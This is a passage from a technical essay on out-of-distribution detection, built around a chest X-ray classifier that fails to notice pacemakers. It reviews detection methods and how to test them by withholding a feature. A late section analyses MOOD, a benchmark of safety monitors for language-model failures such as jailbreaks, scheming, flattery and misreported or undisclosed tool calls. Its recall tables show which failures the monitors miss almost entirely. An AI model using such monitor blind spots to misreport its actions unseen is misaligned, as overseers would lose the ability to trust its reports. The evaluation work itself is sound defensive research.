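The Mahalanobis distance improved much less, from 0.540 to 0.588. Images of new classes still produced fewer strong activations than images of known classes. The extra classes seem to have made the absence of familiar features easier to detect without making the network respond to new features.

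CIFAR-100 is a favourable test because its classes come in 20 groups of five related classes, such as five kinds of fish. With 80 of the other 99 classes in training, a new class had a 99.9% chance of having at least one class from its own group among them.

A hospital could try the same thing by labelling catheters, chest tubes and surgical wires. The network might then learn features for metal edges that also respond to pacemakers. This assumes that the new feature resembles something the developer thought to label. A score based on the largest of the three diagnosis logits could still miss a pacemaker beside clearly visible lungs, so the hospital would also need a score that uses the extra features. The result of 0.588 suggests the Mahalanobis distance may not use them well.

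### Networks that preserve distances

Another way to keep information is to enforce the distance limits introduced earlier as a remedy for feature collapse. Many networks compute a layer as $h(x)=x+g(x)$. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $c<1$, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;(1+c)\,\|x-x'\| .$$

Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit by scaling down the weight matrices inside $g$. Two well-known detectors combine it with a measure of distance from the training data. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) uses an output layer whose uncertainty grows with that distance. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fits a Gaussian to the representations of each class.

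The guarantee weakens with depth. With $c=0.5$, ten layers can still shrink a distance by a factor of 1,024. The lower limit also fails for some pairs of images once a network reduces 50,176 pixels to 512 numbers, because any continuous map to fewer dimensions gives some different images the same representation.

Even preserving distances perfectly would do little to help detect pacemakers. Suppose two familiar scans typically differ by 0.15 in every pixel, so the distance between them is about 34. A pacemaker that covers 20 × 20 pixels and changes each by 0.5 moves a scan by 10. If that change is unrelated to the differences between patients, the scan's distance from other patients' scans rises only from 34 to 35. A new scanner that changes every pixel by 0.3 would raise it to 75. The approach therefore works better for new scanners than for pacemakers because it relies on the new feature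 changing much of the image.

### Larger networks and more data

Pre-training on a very large image collection can produce useful learned features without anyone choosing extra classes. Li and colleagues accept that larger networks and more pre-training data reliably improve results on detection benchmarks, but even the largest of their twelve networks still had the oracle error of more than 5% described earlier.

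A richer representation can also add directions that contribute only noise. In the earlier calculation with 512 coordinates, the Mahalanobis distance detected a pacemaker with an AUROC of about 0.58. With 2,048 coordinates and the same shift in one of them, the AUROC fell to 0.54.

Pre-training would help most if its data included X-rays with pacemakers. The network could then have learned a feature that responds to pacemakers. This feature would hardly vary across the hospital's own training scans, so a strong response to a pacemaker would stand out. Pre-training offers less protection against a device invented afterward, because its data may contain nothing similar.

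### Novel features as unexplained observations

None of these methods can recover a pacemaker that the network has discarded from its representation. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, instead measure how much of the image itself the network's output does not explain. Their setting is anomaly detection, in which all familiar images form a single "normal" class.

Their network is a vision transformer built from B-cos units. For an input $x$ and weights $w$ at an angle $\theta$, such a unit computes

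$$\|x\|\,\|w\|\,|\cos\theta|^{B}\,\mathrm{sign}(\cos\theta).$$

With $B=1$, this is an ordinary linear unit. Sivaprasad and Fritz generally used $B=1.5$, which reduces the response at 60 degrees from 0.5 to 0.35 of its maximum. Because units respond strongly only to inputs that closely match their weights, training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images. For a given image, the network is equivalent to a single linear map, so its output is $W(x)\cdot x$, where $W(x)$ is a pattern the same size as the image and serves as the explanation of the output.

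The method has five steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian to the normal images and draw artificial outliers from it.
2. Take a network pre-trained on ImageNet and train it to tell normal images from the outliers.
3. For a test image, add the distances from its representation to the two nearest normal training representations. This is the familiarity score.
4. Compute the explanation $W(x)$ and the novelty score $1-\cos\angle(W(x),x)$.
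5. Put the two scores on the same scale and add them.

The novelty score in step 4 is one minus the cosine between the image and its explanation, and it does not use the stored representations of normal images. Suppose an image has two coordinates, one for the lungs and one for a pacemaker. If the image is (3, 2) and the explanation is (1, 0), the cosine is 0.83 and the novelty score is 0.17. Without the pacemaker, the image is (3, 0) and the score is 0. The method can therefore detect a pacemaker even if it does not change the representation.

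The method would miss a pacemaker that the network mistakes for fluid, because the explanation could then point in the direction (3, 2), and the novelty score would again be 0. Small objects are also hard to detect. If a pacemaker contributes 2% of an image's total squared brightness and the explanation doesn't change, the cosine falls by only 1%, for example from 0.600 to 0.594. Familiar parts of the image can also go unexplained. A network trained to detect fluid probably won't explain the shoulder bones, so the method assumes that the unexplained part varies little among familiar scans.

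For new classes, Sivaprasad and Fritz compare the explanation with the output of a later layer instead of with the pixels. They chose the layer to suit the type of anomaly in each benchmark, which a hospital could not do if it didn't know what its training data lacked.

#### Results and ablation

The combined score had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, on six of the eight benchmark datasets. The paper claims an average gain of more than 2.5 points over the next best method, but its listed results average 0.946 for the combined score and 0.939 for the runner-up, a gain of less than one point.

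An ablation paired each CIFAR-10 class with the CIFAR-100 class hardest to distinguish from it. Adding the novelty score to the familiarity score improved results for seven of the ten classes and left the other three unchanged. With dogs as the normal class and wolves as the anomaly, performance rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The paper also reports about 40% fewer errors on three benchmarks, although it calls them false negatives in one place and false positives in another. The 40% figure depends on using the ideal threshold for each class, which a hospital would not know.

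### Scoring one region at a time

MVTec, which has photographs of manufactured products with small local defects, is the benchmark most like the pacemaker problem. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.893 on it, compared with 0.879 for the best of the five methods designed mainly to detect new classes. But PatchCore, which compares small regions of an image with stored regions from normal images, reached 0.991.

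A detector that scores each image region separately keeps the full response at each position, which averaging would dilute. Scoring regions can also help if detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, as the familiarity hypothesis proposes, because the patch containing the pacemaker doesn't look like lung, even if the scan as a whole looks familiar.

PatchCore relies on normal regions looking much alike from one image to the next. On the seven datasets of new classes, its AUROC ranged from 0.581 to 0.783. Chest X-rays are more standardised than most photographs, but patients vary more than manufactured parts do, so PatchCore's result on MVTec may not hold for them.

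In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) scores whole objects in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. A separate program draws a box around each animal, a classifier computes logits for each box, and one of the novelty scores averages the largest logit from each box. If a zebra has a largest logit of 10 and an unknown species beside it has 3, the average is 6.5. A score that used only the highest logit in the picture would be 10, which would hide the unknown animal. A different score detects new conditions such as fog or darkness by estimating how common the image's early-layer features are among familiar images.

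The hospital could do the same if it had a program that could find implanted objects, including kinds absent from its training data. Proponents of the familiarity hypothesis suggest training a detector to find generally interesting image content, then flagging any region it finds that activates few of the classifier's learned features. This would work for a pacemaker that the classifier ignores but fail for one that strongly activates the features for fluid.

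### Using what small weights discard

COSTARR, a detector by Rabinowitz and colleagues, uses the whole representation and recovers information that the classifier's last layer suppresses. Let $F$ be the representation and $w$ the weights for the predicted class. The logit is the sum of the products $F_iw_i$, plus a constant. COSTARR appends the list of these products, $H$, to $F$. It takes the cosine between this longer vector and its average over correctly classified training images of the predicted class, then rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The final score is this similarity multiplied by the logit, also rescaled to between 0 and 1, and a low score indicates novelty.

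$H$ contains no information that is missing from $F$, because the weights are fixed. Its effect is to change how much each learned feature counts. If $\mu$ is the average of $F$ for the class, the average of $H$ is $\mu$ multiplied by the weights, so the cosine equals

$$\frac{\sum_i(1+w_i^2)\,F_i\,\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i(1+w_i^2)\,F_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i(1+w_i^2)\,\mu_i^2}} .$$

A learned feature with a weight of 0 counts once here, though it adds nothing to the logit, and one with a weight of 1 counts twice here.

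In the earlier example, the first two of three coordinates are the logits, and the third does not affect either of them. That example shows which pacemakers this method would catch.

| Scan | Representation | Largest logit | COSTARR similarity | Third coordinate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scan | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Ordinary variation | (4, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.992 | 0 |
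| Pacemaker, weak response | (4, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.992 | 10 |
| Pacemaker, strong response | (4, 0, 5) | 4 | 0.875 | 50 |
| Pacemaker that resembles the diagnosis | (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 1.000 | 0 |

COSTARR detects the strong response, which doesn't show up in the largest logit. It gives the weak response the same similarity as ordinary variation because it doesn't account for how much each coordinate normally varies. The method therefore depends on a new feature strongly activating learned features that usually have low activations for the predicted class.

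Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five networks trained on ImageNet and four sets of new images. They fixed the threshold in advance using other familiar and new images, then measured overall accuracy. COSTARR had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of network and image set, ahead of the next best method by 0.001 to 0.053. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for familiar images and 8.14 for the new images most confidently assigned to that class. The average COSTARR scores for the same two groups were 0.647 and 0.369.

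The ablations used a measure of how well a method both classifies familiar images and rejects new ones. The table gives the results for NINCO, the collection checked for familiar objects.

| Version | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted features $H$ only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Unweighted features $F$ only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Both, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.812 |

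On Hiera-H, a large transformer, either set of features alone does almost as well as the full method, so there is little evidence that both are needed. On ResNet-50, the drop to 0.365 is hard to interpret because the versions without the logit also choose the class by similarity, and choosing the wrong class lowers the result. All the new images were textures or new kinds of object, and none of the tests added a new object to an otherwise familiar image.

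### Null spaces and residuals

Residual methods would detect the weak response in the table, because they measure change in directions that normally carry little information. A last layer with three diagnoses can use at most three independent directions of the representation, so with 512 learned features, at least 509 independent directions have no effect on the logits. These make up the layer's null space. *CORE* (2026) splits each representation into the part that the classifier uses and an orthogonal remainder, scores both, and adds the results. Its average AUROC across five combinations of model and dataset was 0.849, and it ranked first in three of them.

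A classifier with more classes than learned features may have no null space. According to *NECO* (2023), the established method ViM avoids this problem by using the data instead of the weights. It finds the directions in which familiar representations vary most and keeps the first $d$ of them as columns of a matrix $P$. The residual is whatever lies outside these directions:

$$r=(I-PP^\top)(h-\mu).$$

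In the three-coordinate example with $d=2$, the residual is the third coordinate. A weak response to a pacemaker makes the residual ten times its usual size, but a pacemaker that resembles the diagnosis leaves no residual.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) points out that ViM assumes new inputs have more of their energy in the residual. The detector in *NECO* makes the stronger assumption that a new input's projection onto the first $d$ directions is close to zero. That may be true of a new kind of object, but a scan with a pacemaker still shows the lungs. In the example, the scan with a weak response has the projection (4, 0), the same as an average familiar scan.

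How a detector measures the residual also matters. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that ordinary nearest-neighbour distance is insensitive to anomalies in the residual because components along the main directions are so much larger. It proposes scoring the main directions and the residual separately, and suggests using this method to monitor image sensors, since sensor noise appears mostly in the residual. For example, a hospital might use it to detect that images are coming from a new scanner.

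*MaRS* (2026) applies Mahalanobis distance to the residual, which gives more weight to the directions in which the residual varies least. In a comparison of two microscope image datasets, more than 90% of the residual variance among familiar images lay in fewer than a third of the directions. The ratio of new images' deviations to familiar images' deviations was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. This supports the approach for that pair of datasets, although Balachandran's text experiments, described earlier, may show the opposite.

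### Sparse autoencoders

Work from 2026 uses a sparse autoencoder to try to make the representation easier to inspect. The autoencoder converts a representation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then reconstructs the original from them. This version keeps only the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, which encourages each latent to stand for one recognisable pattern.

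Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a vision transformer's representations of ImageNet images. For each class, they identified the latents with the highest average activation. New images activated the main latents of whichever class the network predicted, but less strongly than real members of that class, and the activation was spread more evenly. Their score divides these activations by their total and measures how far the resulting proportions $p_i$ are from the class average $q_i$:

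$$\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose the main latents for effusion have average activations of 6, 3 and 1, so their proportions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An image with activations of 1, 1 and 1 gets a score of 0.24. A scan with a pacemaker and ordinary signs of effusion gets 0, even if the pacemaker strongly activates a fourth latent, because the score leaves that latent out. The pacemaker could change the score by displacing one of the main latents from the $k$ active ones. If it displaced the weakest, the score would rise to 0.11. The score still measures familiarity, and it relies on a new input disturbing the usual pattern for its predicted class.

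Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train an autoencoder at each of several layers. At each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between all of an image's latents and the average latents for its predicted class, then average the similarities across layers. An unexpected latent lowers the similarity, so this method could detect a pacemaker even if its trace fades before the last layer.

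On eight sets of new images, the method's average AUROC with a vision transformer was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With a ResNet-50, it averaged 0.896, only slightly above ViM's 0.893. On classes similar to the training classes, the largest logit worked better with the ResNet-50, scoring 0.725 compared with the method's 0.643. Textures were easiest to detect at earlier layers, while the new objects in NINCO were easiest to detect at the last layer.

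Much of the benefit may come from using several layers. Adding earlier layers improved a nearest-neighbour detector more than it improved the autoencoder method, although the nearest-neighbour detector's final results were lower. Karmacharya and colleagues also used a vision-language model to label each latent based on the 25 training images that activated it most. At the hospital, none of those images would show a pacemaker, so a latent that responded to a pacemaker might be labelled something like "bright edge".

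Neither method uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which would be a natural measure of what the latents don't capture. Training only on familiar scans doesn't teach an autoencoder to reconstruct a pacemaker's effect on the representation, so the error could reveal one. It would still miss a pacemaker whose effect resembled that of fluid.

### Supplying examples of novelty

Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs can correct that last mistake, because it gives the network a reason to distinguish the new object from fluid. Outlier exposure does this by training a classifier to be uncertain on a set of outliers. For $K$ classes, the loss is

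$$\mathbb E_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

With three diagnoses, an outlier that gets probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 adds about 3.08 to the second average. An outlier that gets 1/3 for each diagnosis adds about 1.10, the minimum.

Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without a varied set of photographs as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look quite different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy on familiar images and, by more than 10%, on images whose appearance had changed but whose labels had not.

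If the hospital used scans with other devices as outliers, the network might learn to be uncertain whenever a scan contains metal. This could flag scans in which it would otherwise mistake a pacemaker for fluid, but it would also make the network uncertain about pacemaker patients whose effusion is obvious. The method assumes that the outliers resemble the new feature and that an unfamiliar object is a good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but the second assumption is wrong when the novelty is benign.

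Another option is to add an "other" class to the classifier. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers. An "other" class trained on catheters might catch pacemakers if the network relied on their metallic appearance, but it could miss them if the network had learned to detect long, thin tubes instead.

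A scan that shows a pacemaker still has a correct diagnosis, but a classifier with an "other" class can report either the device or the disease, not both. A separate yes-or-no output for unfamiliar devices would avoid this, although it would depend on its training examples as much as the "other" class does.

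## Building a test by withholding a feature

A hospital can't collect examples of an unforeseen feature to test whether a detector would notice one, because as soon as somebody thinks of the feature, the developer can add it to the training data. The usual substitute is to withhold a known feature from training and test the detector on inputs that contain it.

Large pre-trained models add a second difficulty, because it is hard to find anything absent from their training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, faced this problem with monitors, which read a language model's conversations and flag unsafe ones. Existing monitors have been trained on vast collections of safety data. Finding several kinds of failure new to all of them would be a research project in itself, and developers would probably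 train the next generation of models on the results. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own monitors on data that excluded certain known failures.

### The procedure

For pacemakers, the test has seven steps:

1. Write a definition of the feature that someone can apply to a single scan.
2. Remove every scan that meets the definition from the training data.
3. Check the training set for leftover pacemakers and the test set for scans that lack one.
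4. Add control scans from the same source as the pacemaker scans, but without pacemakers.
5. Add scans with harmless new features.
6. Repeat the test with other withheld features.
7. Choose all the detector's settings without using the withheld scans.

### Defining and removing the feature

An existing label may be too coarse. CheXpert's label for support devices covers catheters and central lines as well as pacemakers. Anthony and Kamnitsas found it inadequate, so they sorted scans by hand into those with no device, those that definitely had a pacemaker, and unclear cases. Without the unclear category, a labeller would have to guess whether each doubtful scan belonged in the training set or the test set, and a wrong guess would contaminate that set.

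The definition of the withheld feature also affects what the test measures. If Anthony and Kamnitsas had removed only pacemakers instead of every device, the network could have learned features for wires and metal from the other devices, and the result would apply to a hospital whose training scans included those devices.

Examples of the withheld feature left in the training data can make that feature look ordinary to a detector. In the earlier three-coordinate example, a pacemaker scan had a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100 because the third coordinate hardly varied in training. If 1% of the training scans had shown the same pacemaker effect, the estimated variance of that coordinate would have roughly doubled and the squared distance would have been about 49. At 10%, the squared distance would have been about 8, barely above the threshold of 7.8. A nearest-neighbour detector is even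 more sensitive to leftover examples, since a single one could give every pacemaker scan in the test set a close neighbour.

Deleting the training examples that most resemble the test images does not reliably remove a feature. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Earlier work had removed near-copies of standard test images from a web collection of about 200 million images, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than 11 million, were still sketches, paintings or other renditions. So when CLIP trained on the remaining images and still did well on sketches and paintings, it only appeared to be generalising to an unseen style.

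To remove the whole style, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 images from the collection by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions. To keep renditions out, they set a strict threshold, at which 98% of the images accepted as natural in a validation sample were natural. This left 57 million images, less than half of the natural photographs they estimated were in the collection.

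A CLIP model trained on the 57 million photographs averaged 22.0% accuracy on rendition test sets, compared with 40.7% for a model trained on the same number of randomly drawn images. The two models scored 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively, on natural photographs. The experiment measured classification rather than detection, but it shows how misleading a test can be when only near-copies of the test images are removed from the training data.

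### Auditing both sets

A hospital can check a random sample of its training scans for any that still show the withheld feature, but finding none doesn't prove the whole set is free of it. If nobody finds a pacemaker in 300 scans, the true share could still be about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or 100 scans out of 10,000.

The test set needs the opposite check. Suppose the hospital identifies pacemaker patients from billing records, and 20% of the resulting scans predate the operation. If a detector flags 80% of real pacemaker scans and 5% of ordinary ones, its measured recall is

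$$0.8\times80\%+0.2\times5\%=65\%.$$

The detector loses 15 percentage points for correctly treating ordinary scans as ordinary.

This fault is common in image benchmarks. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets that researchers had used as out-of-distribution test data for networks trained on ImageNet. They counted how many images contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ignoring unclear cases.

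| Collection | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is apparent from the category names. Places has a "hayfield" category, for example, and ImageNet has a "hay" class. Other familiar objects appear by accident, such as oranges behind a flying fox, and finding them requires looking at the picture.

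If a detector scores the contaminating images like any other familiar images, and they make up a share $c$ of the test set, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}+\frac c2 .$$

On Places, a perfect detector would therefore reach only 0.70. The earlier comparison of the largest logit with the Mahalanobis distance used SSB-Hard for its similar classes. With a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images, a perfect detector would appear to miss about 40% of SSB-Hard. The miss rates of over 50% reported in that comparison make both scores look much worse than they are, unless someone had cleaned the images first.

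Contamination can also favour the weaker model. In the flying fox picture, a vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a failure to detect something new. A less accurate network misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, which counted as a success. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the share of new images that the transformer missed fell by 25.6 percentage points when the detection score was the largest softmax probability and by 33.2 when it was the Mahalanobis distance.

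The replacement dataset, NINCO, contains 5,879 individually inspected images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses it, along with a similar collection called ImageNet-OOD. NINCO doesn't count an image as new if it contains any familiar object. That suits tests of semantic shift, but it would exclude an X-ray showing a pacemaker beside two familiar lungs, so good results on NINCO are little evidence that a method can detect pacemakers.

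### A control set from the same source

Suppose the first hospital has no pacemaker scans to withhold and borrows some from the second. A detector flags 70% of them. If it also flags 65% of the second hospital's scans without pacemakers, it is mostly responding to the scanner. Without those control scans, the first hospital would attribute the full 70% to pacemakers.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found this kind of error in tests of new classes. They took their new classes from the larger collection of about 21,000 that includes ImageNet's 1,000, so new and familiar images had been gathered and labelled in the same way. They excluded classes that overlapped with familiar ones or were hard to tell apart from them, such as violas, which resemble violins. After about 26 hours of manual selection and review, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

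The table compares this set with OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source. The figures are average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 |

ViM's lead over the largest probability disappears when the source is the same. The two sets also contain different classes, so the change of source may not explain the whole drop. But a second experiment also suggests that differences other than class affect the scores. Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on distinguishing photographs of new classes from sketches of familiar ones. All nine had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning that the familiar objects tended to be scored as more novel than the new ones, because of the drawing style.

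Yang and colleagues also suggest an extra check that takes little compute: running the detector on a network with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so the AUROC should be 0.5. It was 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but even with untrained networks, several detectors flagged blurred photographs and rated noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary photographs. If a detector separates pacemaker scans from ordinary scans with an untrained network, it is responding to something in the images unrelated to training.

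Even within a single hospital, pacemaker patients differ from others in age and illness, so withholding their scans may leave a younger training set. Anthony and Kamnitsas's work on CheXpert includes evidence that detectors can respond to such differences. They trained a network only on men's scans and could then distinguish women's scans with an AUROC of 0.722 at the best position in the network.

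The control scans should therefore match the pacemaker scans in source and in the patients' age and illness. Editing an image gives a closer match because the control comes from the same patient, as when Anthony and Kamnitsas covered rulers and annotations. A detector may flag the covered patch itself as unusual, so the edited images need checking too.

### Harmless novelty, repetition and tuning

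If a test counts every new input as something to catch, a detector that flags everything unfamiliar gets a perfect score. The hospital should therefore include harmless novelties, such as a necklace or a new style of text marker, and count how many the detector flags. It should also record which pacemaker scans are benign novelties, since flagging those does little for patients.

One withheld feature isn't enough, because a detector's performance on pacemakers may not carry over to other features. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that the performance of some methods varied drastically between detection tasks. In tests with artificial objects, Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the layer weighting that best detected a grey square worked less well for a white ring, and vice versa. A hospital that tested only pacemakers could choose a detector that misses chest tubes.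 The hospital should also choose the features before seeing any results, or it may keep only those the detector catches.

Tuning on the withheld scans undermines the purpose of withholding them. On the first of the two CheXpert networks, summing the Mahalanobis distances from all layers with equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.645 for pacemakers. The best single position gave the 0.751 reported earlier, but choosing it requires knowing about pacemakers, so Anthony and Kamnitsas label that figure an upper bound. Techapanurak and Okatani point to earlier studies in which detectors tuned on one kind of new input did poorly on another, and they tested only versions that needed no examples of new inputs.

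A developer who needs new inputs to make design choices can divide the withheld features into two groups. Scans with catheters or chest tubes could guide the design, for example, while the pacemaker scans stay unused until a single final test.

### Classes, attributes, domains and dates

The procedure above withholds an attribute, but researchers also withhold classes, whole domains or everything after a certain date.

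| What the developer withholds | Hospital example | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class | Train without pneumonia scans | Labels already exist | The new disease has no correct answer |
| An attribute | Train without pacemakers | The correct diagnosis still exists | Someone must label the attribute |
| A domain | Train without one scanner | Resembles a move to a new hospital | Many things change at once |
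| A period | Train on scans up to 2023 | Nobody has to name the feature | Nobody knows at first what changed |

Withholding a class is easy and tests semantic shift directly, but it can't show how often novelty is harmless, because the classifier gets every image of the withheld class wrong. If the developer withholds an attribute instead, they can measure both detection and diagnostic accuracy on the same scans. *DIsoN* (2025) uses rulers, written annotations and pacemakers as withheld attributes, and tests changes of domain separately on microscope images of tissue.

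The choice of what to withhold can change which detector performs best. According to the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), methods based on Mahalanobis distance tend to do well when the context of an image changes and poorly when its class is new. In one test with new classes, Techapanurak and Okatani fine-tuned pre-trained networks on 46 kinds of food and withheld 47 others. The largest softmax probability detected the withheld foods with an AUROC of 0.846, while the better of two Mahalanobis versions reached 0.619. A hospital that tested only with withheld diseases might reject the Mahalanobis distance, even if it were the best method for detecting images from a new scanner.

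Splitting data by date comes closest to testing a detector on a real surprise. Techapanurak and Okatani describe an outdoor surveillance camera whose pictures deteriorate as it ages, and a hospital's later scans would contain whatever had changed since training. But familiar features also become more or less common over time, and a year of scans may include very few new features. Someone has to examine the later scans to learn whether the detector missed anything. If a network was pre-trained after the cut-off date, its pre-training data may already include the changes.

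### MOOD: seven withheld failures of language models

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) in May 2026, and it follows most of the steps above. Its main training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and a second set has 533,620 general instruction-following examples. Anyone using the benchmark may build monitors only from these data and a pre-trained model.

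The main monitor is a safety classifier, a language model fine-tuned to predict whether a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues added two novelty scores to it: the perplexity of the conversation, and the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's last-layer representation from those of safe training conversations. The combined score is

$$S=S_{\text{classifier}}+\lambda\,S_{\text{novelty}} .$$

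They chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so this setting didn't depend on the withheld failures. They then set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. With 2,160 such conversations in the test, that is about 22 false alarms.

#### The controls and the audit

Three of the seven test sets pair unusual responses with prompts drawn from the same distribution as the training prompts, so a detector can't succeed on them by recognising an unusual prompt. Feng and colleagues also found that the conversations in the test sets overlapped heavily with the training data in length and reading difficulty.

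The other four sets have unusual prompts but no matching set of harmless ones. For example, MOOD has conversations in which the assistant misreports a failed tool call, but no test set in which the assistant reports a failed call honestly. A monitor that flagged every failed call would get a perfect score on the misreporting set.

For the audit, Feng and colleagues described the defining property of each test set to a language model, which judged whether sampled conversations had it. Between 92.8% and 100% of the test conversations did. The researchers also checked two training sets for each of the eight properties, seven failures and one harmless novelty, which gave 16 rates. Ten were below 1%, but the highest was 7.8%, for conversations in which the assistant tries to control the user. At that rate, the full training set would contain about 6,600 such conversations.

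Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge, but the three mistakes they print are test conversations that the judge failed to match, so they don't illustrate the claim. The safety classifier also handled the controlling conversations better than any other withheld set, which one would expect if similar conversations remained in training. The matches and the classifier's performance don't prove a leak, because both would also fit if the controlling conversations merely resembled ordinary unsafe ones.

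#### Results

The table gives recall for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

| Withheld failure | Conversations | Safety classifier | With both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safeguards) | 583 | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Misreported tool calls | 1,458 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Undisclosed tool calls | 1,488 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
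| Scheming (planning towards a hidden harmful aim) | 1,006 | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 1,499 | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The published averages are 38.8% for the classifier alone and 45.7% with both novelty scores. Those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, on which both monitors reach about 91%. Over the seven withheld failures alone, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%, so the novelty scores help slightly more than the headline figures suggest, but from a lower starting point. (Another table in the paper gives the combined average as 44.8%.)

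Nearly all the improvement comes from four of the sets. On the other three, the combined monitor misses about 98% or more of the failures. A few surprising words about a tool call hardly change a conversation's perplexity, whereas flattery runs through an entire response. A misreported tool call is like a pacemaker in that most of what surrounds it is familiar.

The Mahalanobis distance did better on undisclosed tool calls when used without perplexity, with a recall of 8.5%. Feng and colleagues plotted a larger model's representations and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Adding the distance helped most with failures far from this line, such as insecure code, though recall on them remained very low. The researchers suggest that many of the other failures looked familiar because of feature collapse.

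An ensemble of five safety classifiers flagged a conversation when the highest of their scores passed the threshold. Its published average was 37.1%, slightly worse than a single classifier's, because the five classifiers' outputs were highly correlated.

Using both novelty scores together improved the published average for all six models tested, though by only 0.4 percentage points for the largest Gemma model, which Feng and colleagues suspect had unsuitable training settings. In the Qwen2.5 family, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and both scores averaged 36.7%, about the same as the 36.0% of a safety classifier more than 20 times its size. In the Gemma family, however, the smallest model averaged 34.8% with the novelty scores, below the 40.4% that the classifier built on the largest model reached without them.

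Feng and colleagues may have used the withheld failures to choose their version of the Mahalanobis score. They compared six versions, which used representations from either the pre-trained model or the safety classifier and summarised them in different ways. The version they adopted averaged 44.8%, while the other five averaged between 39.3% and 40.6% and the classifier alone averaged 38.8%. The comparison includes the withheld failures, so if it guided the choice, most of the gain from the Mahalanobis distance depends on having seen them. The adopted version also had the highest recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so familiar data could have led to the same choice, but its lead there was only about two conversations in 784.

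#### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To test benign novelty, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The safety classifier alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false positive rate on them to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. Without the Swahili set, the test would have shown only that adding the distance improved recall with 1% false positives.

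After Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that define the Mahalanobis distance, the false positive rate fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%. Developers can therefore correct some false alarms with a few examples once they have found and checked them. The hospital could similarly add to the detector's reference data a few pacemaker scans that a radiologist had confirmed were harmless.

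The correction also makes the detector less likely to flag anything else with the same feature. MOOD has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so it can't show whether the corrected monitor would miss more of them. After a similar correction, the hospital's detector might stop flagging pacemakers that the classifier mistakes for fluid, along with the harmless ones.

#### Whether more varied training is enough

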